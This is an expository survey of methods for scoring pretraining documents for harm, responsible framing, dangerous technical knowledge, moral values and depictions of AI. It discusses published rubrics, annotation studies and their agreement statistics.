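| A student's motorised sunglasses | Llama 3.1, 8B | 4 | Suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure |
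| A rainfall forecast for a Canadian valley | Llama 3.1, 3B | 3 | Financial advice and harmful activity |
| Christmas worksheets for kindergarten | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 3 | Illegal activity |

The sunglasses page opens with a joke about the sun, which explains the radiation reason. The other two reasons have no visible source in the pages, but both appear in the prompt, which offers "financial advice" as a sample reason and gives "illegal activity" as the reason in its worked example. The small models may have copied them.

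Maini and colleagues chose a larger model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and paired it with a distilled classifier. Each page received the higher of the two scores. This rule finds more unsafe pages, as a test against GPT-4o-mini's labels showed:

| | Found, of pages labelled 1 or more | Found, of pages labelled 3 or more | F1 across the six levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89% | 52% | 0.35 |
| Distilled classifier | 77% | 68% | 0.41 |
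| Higher of the two | 95% | 75% | 0.36 |

As the last column shows, the combination was worse at naming the exact level than the classifier alone, because taking the higher score keeps every upward error that either scorer makes. If two scorers each raised a false alarm on 10% of harmless pages, independently, the combination would raise one on 19%. The classifier also read long pages in chunks of 512 tokens and kept the worst chunk's score, which pushes scores up further. Taking the higher score suits a team whose main aim is to keep unsafe text out of the "safe" pile. It is less suitable for deciding how to rewrite a page, where the exact level matters and a false alarm sends a page of Christmas worksheets to a model set up to handle "a very sensitive topic". Minder and colleagues later found many false alarms in the released classifier, which is consistent with this upward bias.

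The rubric is still in use. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had a newer Qwen model apply it to fine-tuning data, the examples developers use to adapt a trained model to new tasks. They compared it with their own method, which estimates how training on an example would change the model, regardless of what the example looks like. Their method picked out failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems, and removing the examples it chose protected models against attack better than removing those the rubric chose. No rubric for responsible writing would flag an arithmetic problem, so such rubrics can miss text that seems harmless but does harm in training.

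### Safe, topical and toxic

Mendu and colleagues use the labels Safe, Topical and Toxic to distinguish discussing a harm from promoting it, which the 0-to-5 scale does not do. They label each page separately for five kinds of harm, and a page is Safe if it has nothing to do with the harm in question. The table gives shortened definitions of Topical and Toxic. Its last two columns show the number of Toxic pages in their test set and how well their scoring prompt identified them.

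| Harm | Topical | Toxic | Toxic pages | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | Neutral records of extremism; criticism of violent ideologies | Promotion of ethnic hatred; endorsement of terrorism | 43 | 0.67 |
| Ideological harm | Analysis of conspiracy theories; studies of social bias | Health disinformation; political radicalisation | 50 | 0.67 |
| Sexual content | Clinical resources; artistic nudity | Exploitation; normalising non-consensual acts | 41 | 0.88 |
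| Illegal activities | Drug-policy debate; ethical-hacking tutorials | Detailed fraud guides; promotion of darknet markets | 21 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | Recovery programmes; clinical guidelines | Romanticised suicide methods; pro-anorexia communities | 12 | 0.69 |

Under this scheme, the suicide-prevention leaflet is Topical and the post glamorising suicide is Toxic, as a developer would want. The massacre history is Topical for hate and violence. The care guide is still a problem because none of the five categories covers neglect, so a scorer following the definitions could mark it Safe.

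The team built its test set from a million random web pages. Few of these were suitable, so GPT-4o first picked out the roughly 50,000 that were even remotely connected with the five harms. The team then sampled across topics to get 491 pages, including some unrelated ones. Two in-house experts, each with more than five years' experience of judging such material, labelled every page independently, discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. They reached an alpha of 0.77, so people can agree fairly well on whether a page promotes a harm, though crowd workers would probably agree less than two specialists with the same employer.

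The scoring prompt, which also runs on GPT-4o, includes sample pages and has the model reason before it answers. Counting a page as Toxic if it is Toxic for any harm, the prompt found 79% of the Toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were correct, for an F1 of 0.83. This is higher than most of the category figures, presumably because a page flagged under the wrong harm still counts. Three things make the numbers less solid than they look. The team refined the prompt to improve its results on this same set. Some categories are tiny: the recall of 0.83 for self-inflicted harm means that the prompt found 10 pages out of 12. And all the figures concern the Toxic label. Mendu and colleagues do not report how well the prompt separates Topical pages from Safe ones, although the Topical category is the scheme's main contribution. (A table caption in one version of the paper even describes Safe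 text as educational, which would put recovery guides in the wrong class.)

The prompt's performance also depends on the model. With Gemini 2 Flash the F1 fell to 0.64, and with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 it fell to 0.06, because that model missed 97% of the Toxic pages. Those models are old, but a developer who reuses the definitions should still retest them on the model that will do the scoring.

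The case for separating the two kinds of page is strongest for hate and violence. The prompt labelled 3.5% of a million FineWeb pages Topical and 0.3% Toxic for this harm. A filter that removed the whole subject would therefore discard nearly twelve pages of reporting, history and criticism for each page that promotes hatred. The scorers are also weakest on this subject, since they tend to misclassify reports of hatred as hatred. The distilled classifier reached an F1 of 0.51 for hate and violence, compared with 0.91 for sexual content.

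Mendu and colleagues define their categories by intent, but a scorer sees only text, so intent in this scheme means the text's apparent function. That is easier to judge than the author's motives and probably more relevant to training. One of their examples of a Toxic page is an article on how to vomit quickly and quietly, from a website about soundproofing. Its author may have meant to help people with stomach trouble, but the page is Toxic because it would help a reader with an eating disorder to purge.

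The scheme also can't rank Topical pages. A first-rate guide for the families of suicidal people gets the same label as a careless news item that doesn't endorse anything, so the scheme protects responsible writing from removal but doesn't reward it.

### Careful writing that is still dangerous

A graduate textbook chapter on a dangerous pathogen might recount the history of an epidemic, explain the treaty that bans biological weapons, warn about laboratory accidents, and then give a complete protocol for growing the organism. Its tone would be exemplary, but that would not make the protocol any less useful to an attacker.

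Scores for tone or stance can't deal with this chapter. For such cases, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, built a filter to remove information useful for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document in the pretraining corpus for harmfulness, and the team removed those above a threshold. It then trained one model on the filtered corpus and another on an unfiltered corpus with the same number of documents.

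The team's test of its classifiers shows that they were designed to judge content rather than tone. The team had no labelled documents, so it made some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless documents. A version of the same model without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, to produce the harmful ones. Both sets are a helpful model's answers to science questions and differ little in manner, so a classifier has to tell them apart mainly by content.

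The filtered model scored 30.8% on WMDP, against 33.7% for the unfiltered one. Since guessing among four answers gives 25%, the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Performance on general knowledge, prose, code and ordinary science did not drop significantly at the chosen threshold. Filtering reduced weapons knowledge modestly. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so it had little weapons knowledge to lose, and the filtered model kept two thirds of that margin.

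The experiment also suggests that a rubric's score on a tidy test set is a poor guide to how well it will work as a filter. The best classifier in the test was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of harmful content, which reached an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team had the small model scan everything and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. The two-step filter slightly raised the trained model's score on WMDP instead of reducing it. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents, and that harm of this kind may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt.

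In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built another filter for information, limited to biology. They used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on sensitive subjects, kept 6,178 of the terms, and flagged any document that contained at least two. They removed all flagged documents from the main part of the corpus, 8.4% of the total. For the smaller, higher-quality part used at the end of training, one version of the pipeline used a classifier to review flagged documents before removing any. Filtering lowered accuracy from 43.2% to about 34% on WMDP biology questions that can't be guessed from the answer options alone, where chance is again 25%. General knowledge hardly changed.

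This filter doesn't assess tone either, and its mistakes are the opposite of those in the Safety Pretraining scale. It doesn't remove documents for profanity or politics, but it removed a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by Covid, and an ordinary review of the causes of Crohn's disease. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately accepted such overfiltering, setting the threshold so low that a probability of about 1% in any part of a document was enough to remove it. They left the hard question of dual-use knowledge, which serves both medicine and weapons, to the WMDP team.

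The differences between the designs are easiest to see on the same documents. The documents here are invented, and no one has run the scorers on them, so the entries follow from the written definitions.

| Document | Safety Pretraining scale | Safe, topical or toxic | Weapons-information filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide-prevention leaflet | 3 | Topical | Keep |
| Textbook chapter with a full pathogen protocol | Probably 0 to 3 | Safe or Topical | Remove |
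| Forum post wishing a plague on a minority, with no technical content | 5 | Toxic | Keep |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why a developer may need both kinds of score. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them can keep a model from learning it. But a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, almost anywhere, because neither requires special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering out toxic text, as Maini and colleagues did in one experiment, has not reliably made models harder to misuse. Their explanation is a hypothesis, and their own test of it used models with only 1.7 billion parameters. If it is right, a developer would do better to remove dangerous information but improve the framing of documents about dangerous subjects.

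### What the rubric would have to ask

A rubric for responsible treatment needs at least four questions, about purpose, context, consequences and operational detail. They are easier to judge with the invented documents side by side:

| Question | Massacre history | Care guide | Textbook chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would a reader who followed the text do? | Nothing harmful | Withhold food from a parent | Grow the pathogen |
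| Does the text supply the context needed to understand the material? | Yes: it attributes the slurs and reports the verdict | No | Yes: history, law and safety |
| Does it show what the harm does to people? | Yes: 212 deaths and a day of mourning | No: hunger appears as a lesson | Yes: the epidemic |
| How much usable instruction does it contain? | None | Some, and it takes no skill | A complete protocol |

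The question about purpose doesn't require the scorer to guess what the author intended. Minder and colleagues use a similar test to judge a model's answers to harmful requests. Their prompt tells the judge to consider whether someone who took the advice would commit the harm or prevent it. A scorer who applies this test to documents catches the care guide, which has no bad words and fits none of the usual categories of harm.

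A rubric that rewards context should not require condemnation in every paragraph. The Duluth caption names the place and year and explains what the postcards were for, which is most of what readers need from an archive. A scale could give such a neutral record a middle score and reserve the top for text that also helps the reader understand why people did this and who suffered. The massacre history shows the consequences through its death toll, without gore. The anchors for consequences should therefore reward information about the victims and leave graphic detail to a separate score.

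Operational detail needs a separate score from the other three, because anyone can put a warning above a set of instructions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sets out how people should rank pairs of requests by harm if their ratings are consistent. Two of its criteria are that a request framed as harm reduction should count as less harmful than a neutral request for the same information, and that two requests that differ only in wording should count as equal. For documents, framing should count towards the context score. The operational detail score should follow the rule about wording, so the same protocol gets the same score whatever surrounds it. A developer can test this by deleting the warnings from the textbook chapter and scoring it again. The context score should fall and the detail score should stay the same.

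The two scores also need different treatment on long documents. A hazardous passage is hazardous wherever it appears, so it is right to score operational detail by splitting the text and keeping the highest score, as O'Brien and colleagues do. To score context, the scorer still has to read the whole document.

*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) separates safety from usefulness in its rubrics for model answers. Rubrics for documents should similarly score framing separately from usable instructions, because the two scores call for different remedies. Added context can improve a page with poor framing and no usable instructions, such as a bare photograph caption. The textbook chapter is already well framed, so the developer can either cut the protocol and keep the rest, or remove the whole chapter and lose its history of the epidemic.

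## How is the moral content of a text annotated?

Most moral writing on the web is about everyday matters, such as a columnist complaining about ungrateful tenants or a parish newsletter thanking its volunteers, rather than weapons, suicide or massacres. To label text like this, researchers have mostly borrowed categories from two psychological theories, moral foundations theory and Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Psychologists developed both to describe people, and the manuals for labelling text came later. Annotators who follow these manuals record which values a text invokes but almost never whether those values are good, which a developer choosing training data would want to know.

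### Five foundations, ten labels

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004 to explain why similar moral themes appear in very different cultures. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the four claims behind the theory: some moral concerns are innate, cultures shape them, people usually make moral judgements quickly and by intuition, and there are several basic moral principles, which can conflict. The theory describes how people judge and does not prescribe which principles they should follow.

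Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, turned moral foundations theory into instructions for labelling tweets. The table gives the five foundations, the problem each supposedly evolved to solve, and some example words from the annotation guide.

| Foundation | Original problem | Words for the virtue | Words for the vice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | Protecting children | protect, compassion | kill, suffer |
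| Fairness/cheating | Gaining from two-way partnerships | equal, justice | unjust, dishonest |
| Loyalty/betrayal | Holding a coalition together | solidarity, nation | betray, abandon |
| Authority/subversion | Getting on within a hierarchy | duty, law | rebel, chaos |
| Purity/degradation | Avoiding disease | sacred, pure | dirty, disgusting |

The team labelled virtues and vices separately, because a demand to end suffering expresses something different from a call for kindness. This gave ten categories, plus "non-moral" for everything else. An annotator first decides whether a tweet has any moral content. If it does, the annotator records the foundation it seems most associated with, then any others that apply.

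Hoover and colleagues warn against reading too literally, for example when someone says they want to "murder" a dog because it is cute. They also warn against guessing at an author's intentions. If someone writes only that everything going on with abortion is reprehensible, a secular liberal might mean restrictions on women's rights, which would fall under fairness, while a conservative Christian might mean abortion itself, which would fall under purity. Annotators should stay close to what is explicit in the text unless an inference is easy to defend.

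### How well the annotators agreed

The corpus contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US election. Thirteen undergraduate research assistants, ten of them left of centre, labelled the tweets, and at least three people labelled each one. Moral language was too rare for random sampling, even on these topics, so for each topic the team picked the 500 tweets whose vocabulary was closest to each of the ten categories and added 500 with scores near zero.

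Agreement was low, as measured by Fleiss's kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. The published column for the whole corpus repeats the Hurricane Sandy figures exactly, probably through a copying error, so the table below summarises the seven topics instead. A tweet counts as having a label if at least half of its annotators chose that label.

| Label | Share of tweets | Median kappa | Lowest and highest topic |
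|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 7% | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Harm | 10% | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| Fairness | 7% | 0.33 | 0.03 to 0.53 |
| Cheating | 11% | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.49 |
| Loyalty | 5% | 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.64 |
| Betrayal | 7% | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.36 |
| Authority | 5% | 0.19 | −0.10 to 0.54 |
| Subversion | 5% | 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.53 |
| Purity | 3% | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Degradation | 6% | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.28 |
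| Non-moral | 47% | 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.57 |

Hoover and colleagues reply that kappa is unduly low for rare labels, and that agreement looks reasonably high after an adjustment for rarity. But for yes-or-no labels, the adjusted figure is just twice the raw agreement minus one, so it overstates agreement on rare labels, as raw agreement does. For example, only 11 of the 4,961 tweets collected for research on hate speech received the care label. For that label, the adjusted figure is 0.97 and kappa is 0.10. Kappa is the more useful figure for a developer who wants to find pages that express care.

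The final labels also hide some of the disagreement. Many election tweets had an even number of annotators, and 61% of the labels assigned to those tweets were chosen by exactly half of the tweet's annotators.

The team chose not to keep training annotators until they agreed. It argued that when trained annotators can't agree on a foundation, the link between the text and that foundation may be weak or even illusory, and that more training would only hide this. This reasoning is sound for research on moral language, but less satisfactory for a developer, who can't tell from a low kappa whether the text is ambiguous or the instructions are bad.

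A later corpus of Reddit comments addressed an ambiguity in the fairness category by splitting it into equality and proportionality, as *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) explains. Someone who wants equal shares for all and someone who wants rewards to match effort both appeal to fairness, but they may be on opposite sides of an argument. Agreement between annotators on the Reddit comments was still only middling.

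### Nineteen values in a circle

Shalom Schwartz defined values as goals that matter to people across situations and guide their lives. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, recount how the list grew. The original theory of 1992 had 10 values and drew on questionnaires from 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. The refined version of 2012 has 19, based on 6,059 people in 10 countries. They fall into four groups:

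- **Openness to change:** self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism.
- **Self-enhancement:** achievement, dominance, resources, face (protecting one's public image).
- **Conservation:** personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, conformity to other people's expectations, humility.
- **Self-transcendence:** caring, dependability, concern for everyone's welfare, concern for nature, tolerance.

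Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, where opposite values tend to conflict. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, so the boundaries between groups are not sharp. Hedonism, for example, could equally be placed in self-enhancement.

The main datasets come from ValueEval, a series of competitions in detecting values automatically. For the 2023 edition, *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) added 4,780 short arguments to an existing collection. Three crowdworkers read each argument and answered a yes-or-no question about each of 54 detailed values. In total, 13 people gave all 774,360 answers. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), workers spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on an argument, or about three seconds per question. The instructions called for one to five values per argument, so workers had no correct way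 to label an argument that invokes none.

The organisers used a statistical model to combine the workers' answers. They then rechecked 727 arguments, including those for which the model's confidence in "yes" and "no" was about equal and all those from two supplementary sources, the *New York Times* and a collection of Islamic sermons and sayings. Conclusions in these two sources often name a value, which confused some of the workers. An argument that names freedom in its conclusion may rest on a different value, such as security, so this seems to be another case of the difference between mentioning a value and using it.

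The organisers moved to longer texts in 2024. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) describes roughly 3,000 texts of 400 to 800 words in eight languages, mostly news articles and party manifestos. Annotators labelled each sentence for the values it expresses and for whether it describes each value as attained (fulfilled) or constrained (thwarted).

### One passage, two sets of labels

Consider an invented post:

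> My grandmother built this bakery from nothing and never took orders from anyone. The chain that bought it throws out bread every night while families queue at the food bank. It's disgusting.

The labels below follow from the written definitions, though real annotators would no doubt disagree about some of them.

| Sentence | Moral foundations | Schwartz values |
|---|---|---|
| The grandmother | Non-moral, or perhaps subversion | Achievement and self-direction in action, both attained |
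| The chain | Harm, perhaps cheating | Concern for everyone's welfare, constrained |
| "It's disgusting" | Degradation by the word, harm by the sense | None without the sentence before it |

The theories differ most on the grandmother who starts a business. Schwartz's list covers anything people strive for, including success, pleasure and excitement, so her independence counts as a value. Moral foundations theory covers only grounds for moral approval and blame, and starting a business does not obviously give grounds for either. Under Schwartz's scheme, a page of career advice can contain many values without any judgment of right and wrong.

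Schwartz's categories are finer than Hoover's for the hungry families. Helping one's own relatives counts as caring, while worrying about strangers counts as concern for everyone's welfare. Hoover's annotators would label both "care". A rubric for training data might well need that distinction, since a text can express devotion to family and indifference to everyone else.

The last sentence shows why the unit of annotation matters. "Disgusting" is one of the guide's example words for degradation, but here it refers to waste and hunger, which an annotator can work out from the whole post but not from the last sentence alone.

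### Four questions that manuals merge

Someone judging the moral content of the bakery post could be asking whether it contains moral language, which value it invokes, whether it describes that value as upheld or violated, or whether the author is right.

Each of the ten tweet labels records which value is involved and whether it is upheld, but not the author's stance. The harm label covers both a tweet that deplores a killing and one that calls for a killing. The guide's only worked example, a line praising anarchy, is correctly labelled subversion, but a complaint about anarchy would get the same label. So a count of harm labels can't distinguish a history of a massacre from the leaflets of the militia that carried it out.

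Asking whether a text uses moral language also doesn't identify harmful text. Annotators marked 90% of the tweets collected for hate speech research as non-moral. Many of these tweets are probably just crude, but a developer who treated "non-moral" as "harmless" would let nearly all of them through.

The labels in the 2024 competition record a value separately from what happens to it. "The militia shot 212 people" is labelled as constraining security, whether a mourner or a killer wrote it. The labels are useful for describing the events in a text, but they don't record what the author thinks of those events.

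Nearly all of these studies leave out the last question, whether the author is right. One reason is that researchers wanted to know whether moral language predicts donations, violent protest or the spread of a message, and they didn't need to judge the writer's case to find out. Another is that people agree less about it. In a corpus on "canceling", the public rejection of someone who has given offence, *That is Unacceptable* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.50 for stance and only 0.22 for acceptability.

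Hoover and colleagues add a more philosophical reason. They argue that moral values are subjective, so an annotator's code has no objective standard to match, and the closest substitute is consensus within some group. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) makes the same point about Chinese posts in almost the same words. But Hoover and colleagues are discussing which foundation a text invokes, not whether its author is right. Their own ten labels also lack an objective standard, so they fixed a set of definitions and measured how far people agreed on applying them. A developer could treat "good values" the same way, provided it states openly whose standard it is using.

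Such a rubric has to add a score for stance to the existing manuals. It also needs a written standard of conduct, like the list of values that Minder and colleagues gave their commentary model, and rules for conflicts between values, because the theories don't rank them. For example, an employee who exposes a fraud betrays the firm but serves fairness, so the rubric has to state whether a page that praises her gains or loses points.

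The guide that recommends withholding supper from an elderly mother shows why a list of values is not enough. An annotator looking for explicit signals could reasonably label it care, because it is about looking after a parent and contains the word "gently". Under Schwartz's scheme, the annotator might choose caring, or even humility, since the mother learns to ask for less. A filter that preferred pages with a lot of care would then keep the guide. The rubric would still need the previous section's question about what a reader who followed the text would do.

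### Do longer context and larger models help?

Even the easier question, which value a sentence invokes, is hard for models. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) used 74,000 English sentences from the 2024 competition, many of them machine translations. Its system for detecting whether a sentence expresses any value reached an F1 of about 0.73. This is only slightly better than the 0.67 a program would score by always answering "yes", since about half the sentences express a value.

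For the 19 individual values, the usual measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 of every value so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The best English system in the competition reached about 0.28. Yeste and Rosso matched that with a standard text classifier, then raised it to 0.315 just by lowering the probability required to assign a label. Their best result, 0.332, came from an ensemble of several classifiers. Language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did worse, even after some training on the task.

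They also tried a two-step design in which one model first discards sentences with no moral content and another labels the rest. It didn't help, because the second model could not recover sentences that the first had wrongly discarded. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports the same result when the first step assigned sentences to broad groups of values. In Hoover's annotation guide, the question about moral content also comes first. This design probably suits people better than models, since an annotator who notices a value later can go back.

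A sentence often makes little sense without its neighbours, so more context should help a model label it. Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested this on the same corpus in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*. Each model labelled one marked sentence, given either that sentence alone, up to two sentences on either side, or the full document. In a further condition, software added two short notes from a collection of 58 on how to define the values and tell them apart. DeBERTa is a small text classifier that the team trained on about 45,000 labelled sentences. The other three are general language models working from the prompt alone. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

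| Model | Parameters | Sentence alone | With neighbours | Full document | Full document and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 184 million | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa large | 435 million | 0.242 | 0.207 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.198 | 0.194 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.215 | 0.193 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral Large | 123 billion | 0.208 | 0.216 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

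Including the full document helped the trained classifiers but not the prompted models. Model size made no consistent difference in either family. The notes improved results in almost every case, by 0.013 to 0.030.

To find out why the notes worked, the team replaced them with random ones from the same collection. The trained classifier improved about as much with random notes, presumably because it learned what the labels mean from seeing the definitions throughout training. Gemma improved reliably only when the notes were relevant to the sentence. If other prompted scorers behave like Gemma, adding general moral guidance to a long rubric will help little, and explaining the distinction needed to score a particular document may help more.

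The same added information can correct a classifier's label for one sentence and introduce an error in another, as two sentences from one news article show. In the first, a minister says that keeping up living standards requires immigration. Given only the sentence, the classifier chose caring. Given the full article and notes on societal security, it chose societal security, which is correct. In the second, a commissioner admits that the handling of irregular arrivals must improve. The correct label is conformity to rules, but the notes led the classifier to wrongly add societal security. Over the whole test set, switching from the sentence to the full document corrected the labels of 1.4 sentences for every one it made wrong, while adding notes corrected only 1.15.

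These results don't show what a current model could do. The largest of the three language models dates from July 2024, and all three answered without seeing examples or reasoning first. The classifiers also had the advantage of training on the same corpus the test came from. But if readers see different values in the same text, the labels may limit how well any model can do.

### When readers see different values

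Epstein and colleagues tested how much readers agree. They recruited 1,079 Americans, who each rated 30 posts from X, covering 5,211 posts with a median of six raters per post. Raters scored each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. They first had to complete a training exercise and pass a short test, so misunderstanding the task should explain only part of their disagreement.

One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. All its raters saw concern for everyone's welfare in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from a stranger's appearance, which is a defensible reading.

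The researchers compared raters by rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put the values in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Compared with an individual rater's scores | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt only | 0.165 |
| Another individual rater | 0.201 |
| The average of all the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on high-agreement posts | 0.294 |
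| A model adjusted to the individual rater | 0.334 |

The figures are low partly because of how agreement is measured. If two raters each find one value in a post, but not the same one, their ratings have a correlation of −0.05, even though they agree that 17 of the 19 values are absent. Epstein and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare methods.

On that basis, the fine-tuned model agrees with a typical rater better than another person does, and about as well as the average of eight or more people. It can do this because it learned from averages, which remove individual quirks. The adjusted model also used each rater's answers to 25 calibration questions, chosen because people had disagreed about them in an earlier study. Since those answers improved its predictions for new posts, some of the disagreement must come from stable differences between people. For 8 of the 19 values,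 including achievement and societal security, how strongly raters held a value themselves predicted how readily they saw it in a post.

It is unclear how much of the disagreement is stable. The adjustment raised the correlation by only 0.04, and much of the remaining disagreement could come from carelessness or a bad day. Having the same people rate the same posts twice would help separate stable differences from these temporary ones. For now, "partly subjective" is a fair description, though the degree varies by value. Individual raters were about 1.6 points away from the average of the others on humility and caring, but only 0.4 on personal security. (Personal security may have been absent from most posts, in which case everyone gave it a 0.) Caring is one of the values people agree on least, which is a problem for anyone hoping to reward kindness.

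### Objections to the categories

Critics of using either theory as a coding scheme point out that its categories overlap. A mention of prayer may suggest purity, or care if the prayer is for a sick friend. Hoover and colleagues respond by letting annotators choose several labels. In earlier work they also asked which foundation was dominant, and annotators agreed far less on that than on which foundations were present. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle on which neighbours are expected to overlap. The standard measures, macro-F1 and the rank correlation, are too harsh because they ignore distance around this circle and penalise a model as much for confusing caring with dependability as for confusing caring with dominance.

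Merging neighbouring values helps a little. When Yeste and Rosso grouped the 19 values into two categories, growth and self-protection, macro-F1 reached 0.58. But labels this broad are of little use to a developer, because growth includes both hedonism and concern for strangers.

Another objection is that the theories and their annotators may reflect the cultures they come from. Zangari and colleagues cite research that found the same five foundations in questionnaires from many cultures, although people in Western countries gave more weight to care and fairness, while people in Eastern countries weighted the five more evenly. In Sweden, five foundations fitted the answers better than two or three did, but still not well, and some versions of the questionnaire in other languages have had problems. Schwartz's theory began with data from 20 countries, so it is harder to dismiss as the product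 of one culture.

Those replies defend the theories as accounts of what people care about, but they don't show that annotators everywhere can find the same categories in text. *Will Annotators Disagree?* uses a dataset whose annotators all had a Western background. The guide for annotating Chinese Weibo posts still explains ambiguity with the example of the secular liberal and the abortion debate, which seems an odd choice for that task.

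The categories of moral foundations theory can work as labels even if its more speculative claims are false, such as the claim that disgust at broken taboos is connected to avoiding disease. According to Zangari and colleagues, the theory itself would fail if any of its four claims proved false, including the claim that some foundations are innate. Labelling only requires that readers can tell the categories apart and that somebody has a use for them.

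Rare labels are the most practical difficulty. Degradation appears in 19% of the tweets about the #MeToo movement but only 0.5% of those about the Baltimore protests. In the 2024 sentences, humility and hedonism are among the rarest values. A neural network trained on the tweets reached an F1 of 0.80 for detecting any moral content, but only 0.41 for purity. Researchers can collect more examples or adjust the classifier's threshold, as Yeste and Rosso did, but neither helps much if annotators can't agree on the few examples that exist.

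### From tweets and arguments to web pages

Several features of these manuals would carry over to a rubric for web pages. For texts of any length, it makes sense to let annotators assign more than one value and to tell them to rely on what the text says rather than guess about its author. The "non-moral" label gives pages such as lists of part numbers a category of their own. Keeping each annotator's answers is also useful because it distinguishes a page that splits its raters evenly from one that none of them found remarkable.

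Trained classifiers transfer less easily to new kinds of text. Hoover and colleagues warn that the moral meaning of a phrase depends on its context. The name of Freddie Gray, whose death in police custody set off the Baltimore protests, probably means something different in tweets supporting Black Lives Matter than in tweets under the rival slogan "All Lives Matter". They recommend labelling some text from any new domain before trusting a classifier there, though training corpora contain thousands of domains.

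The news articles and manifestos in the 2024 competition are the closest to ordinary web pages, and at 400 to 800 words they are about as long as a typical document in a training corpus. However, each label applies to a single sentence. An average text has 28 sentences and about 16 labels, and researchers have yet to establish how to combine the labels into a score for the page. Adding them up would misrepresent the article about immigration, where societal security is the minister's value and the journalist only reported what he said. A page-level score for stance would have to distinguish the minister's values from the journalist's.

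The datasets also leave out much of what a crawler collects. Hoover's team chose topics and tweets that were likely to contain moral language. Epstein's team removed 39% of the public posts it had gathered because an automated filter flagged them as hard to understand or unsuitable to show annotators. It then favoured posts that seemed to express a value. In a raw crawl, moral content would be rarer and the text much messier, so the error rates from these studies may not hold.

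Yeste and Rosso discourage using value labels for automated moderation or high-stakes decisions because they worry that a classifier might misread what people with minority views write. If the labels were used to filter a training corpus, such misreadings would still determine which views a model learns from, although removing a document doesn't silence its author the way moderation can.

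## How is a document's depiction of AI scored?

Web pages portray AI as a tool, a colleague, a threat to humanity or a film villain. Tice and colleagues tested whether such portrayals shape a model's behaviour by training models on web text with and without AI discourse, meaning text that describes AI systems or their behaviour. To find this text, they ran a crude filter over a whole training corpus of about 550 billion tokens. More discerning schemes exist, but they come from studies of news and research papers.

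### A blocklist for a whole corpus

The filter is a list of 685 terms that the team compiled by hand. Some terms flag a page on their own. The rest flag a page only if it contains both a word for an intelligent entity and a word from one of the negative categories.

| Category | Terms | Examples | Flags a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | Alone |
| Fictional AI characters | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet | Alone |
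| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Alone |
| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Alone |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | With a negative term |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, deceives | With an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, evil | With an entity |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | extinction | With an entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | With an entity |

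(RLHF is a training method based on human ratings, and HAL 9000 is the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.)

The software searches the whole page, so the two words of a pair can be far apart and unrelated. A report on a school's robot contest that mentions the team's goals would match. Unless the patterns contain exceptions, the filter would also flag pages about electrical substations, because a transformer is both a type of neural network and a device used in substations. It would flag travel guides to the Malaysian city of Miri too, because the software ignores capitalization and MIRI is the name of a research institute.

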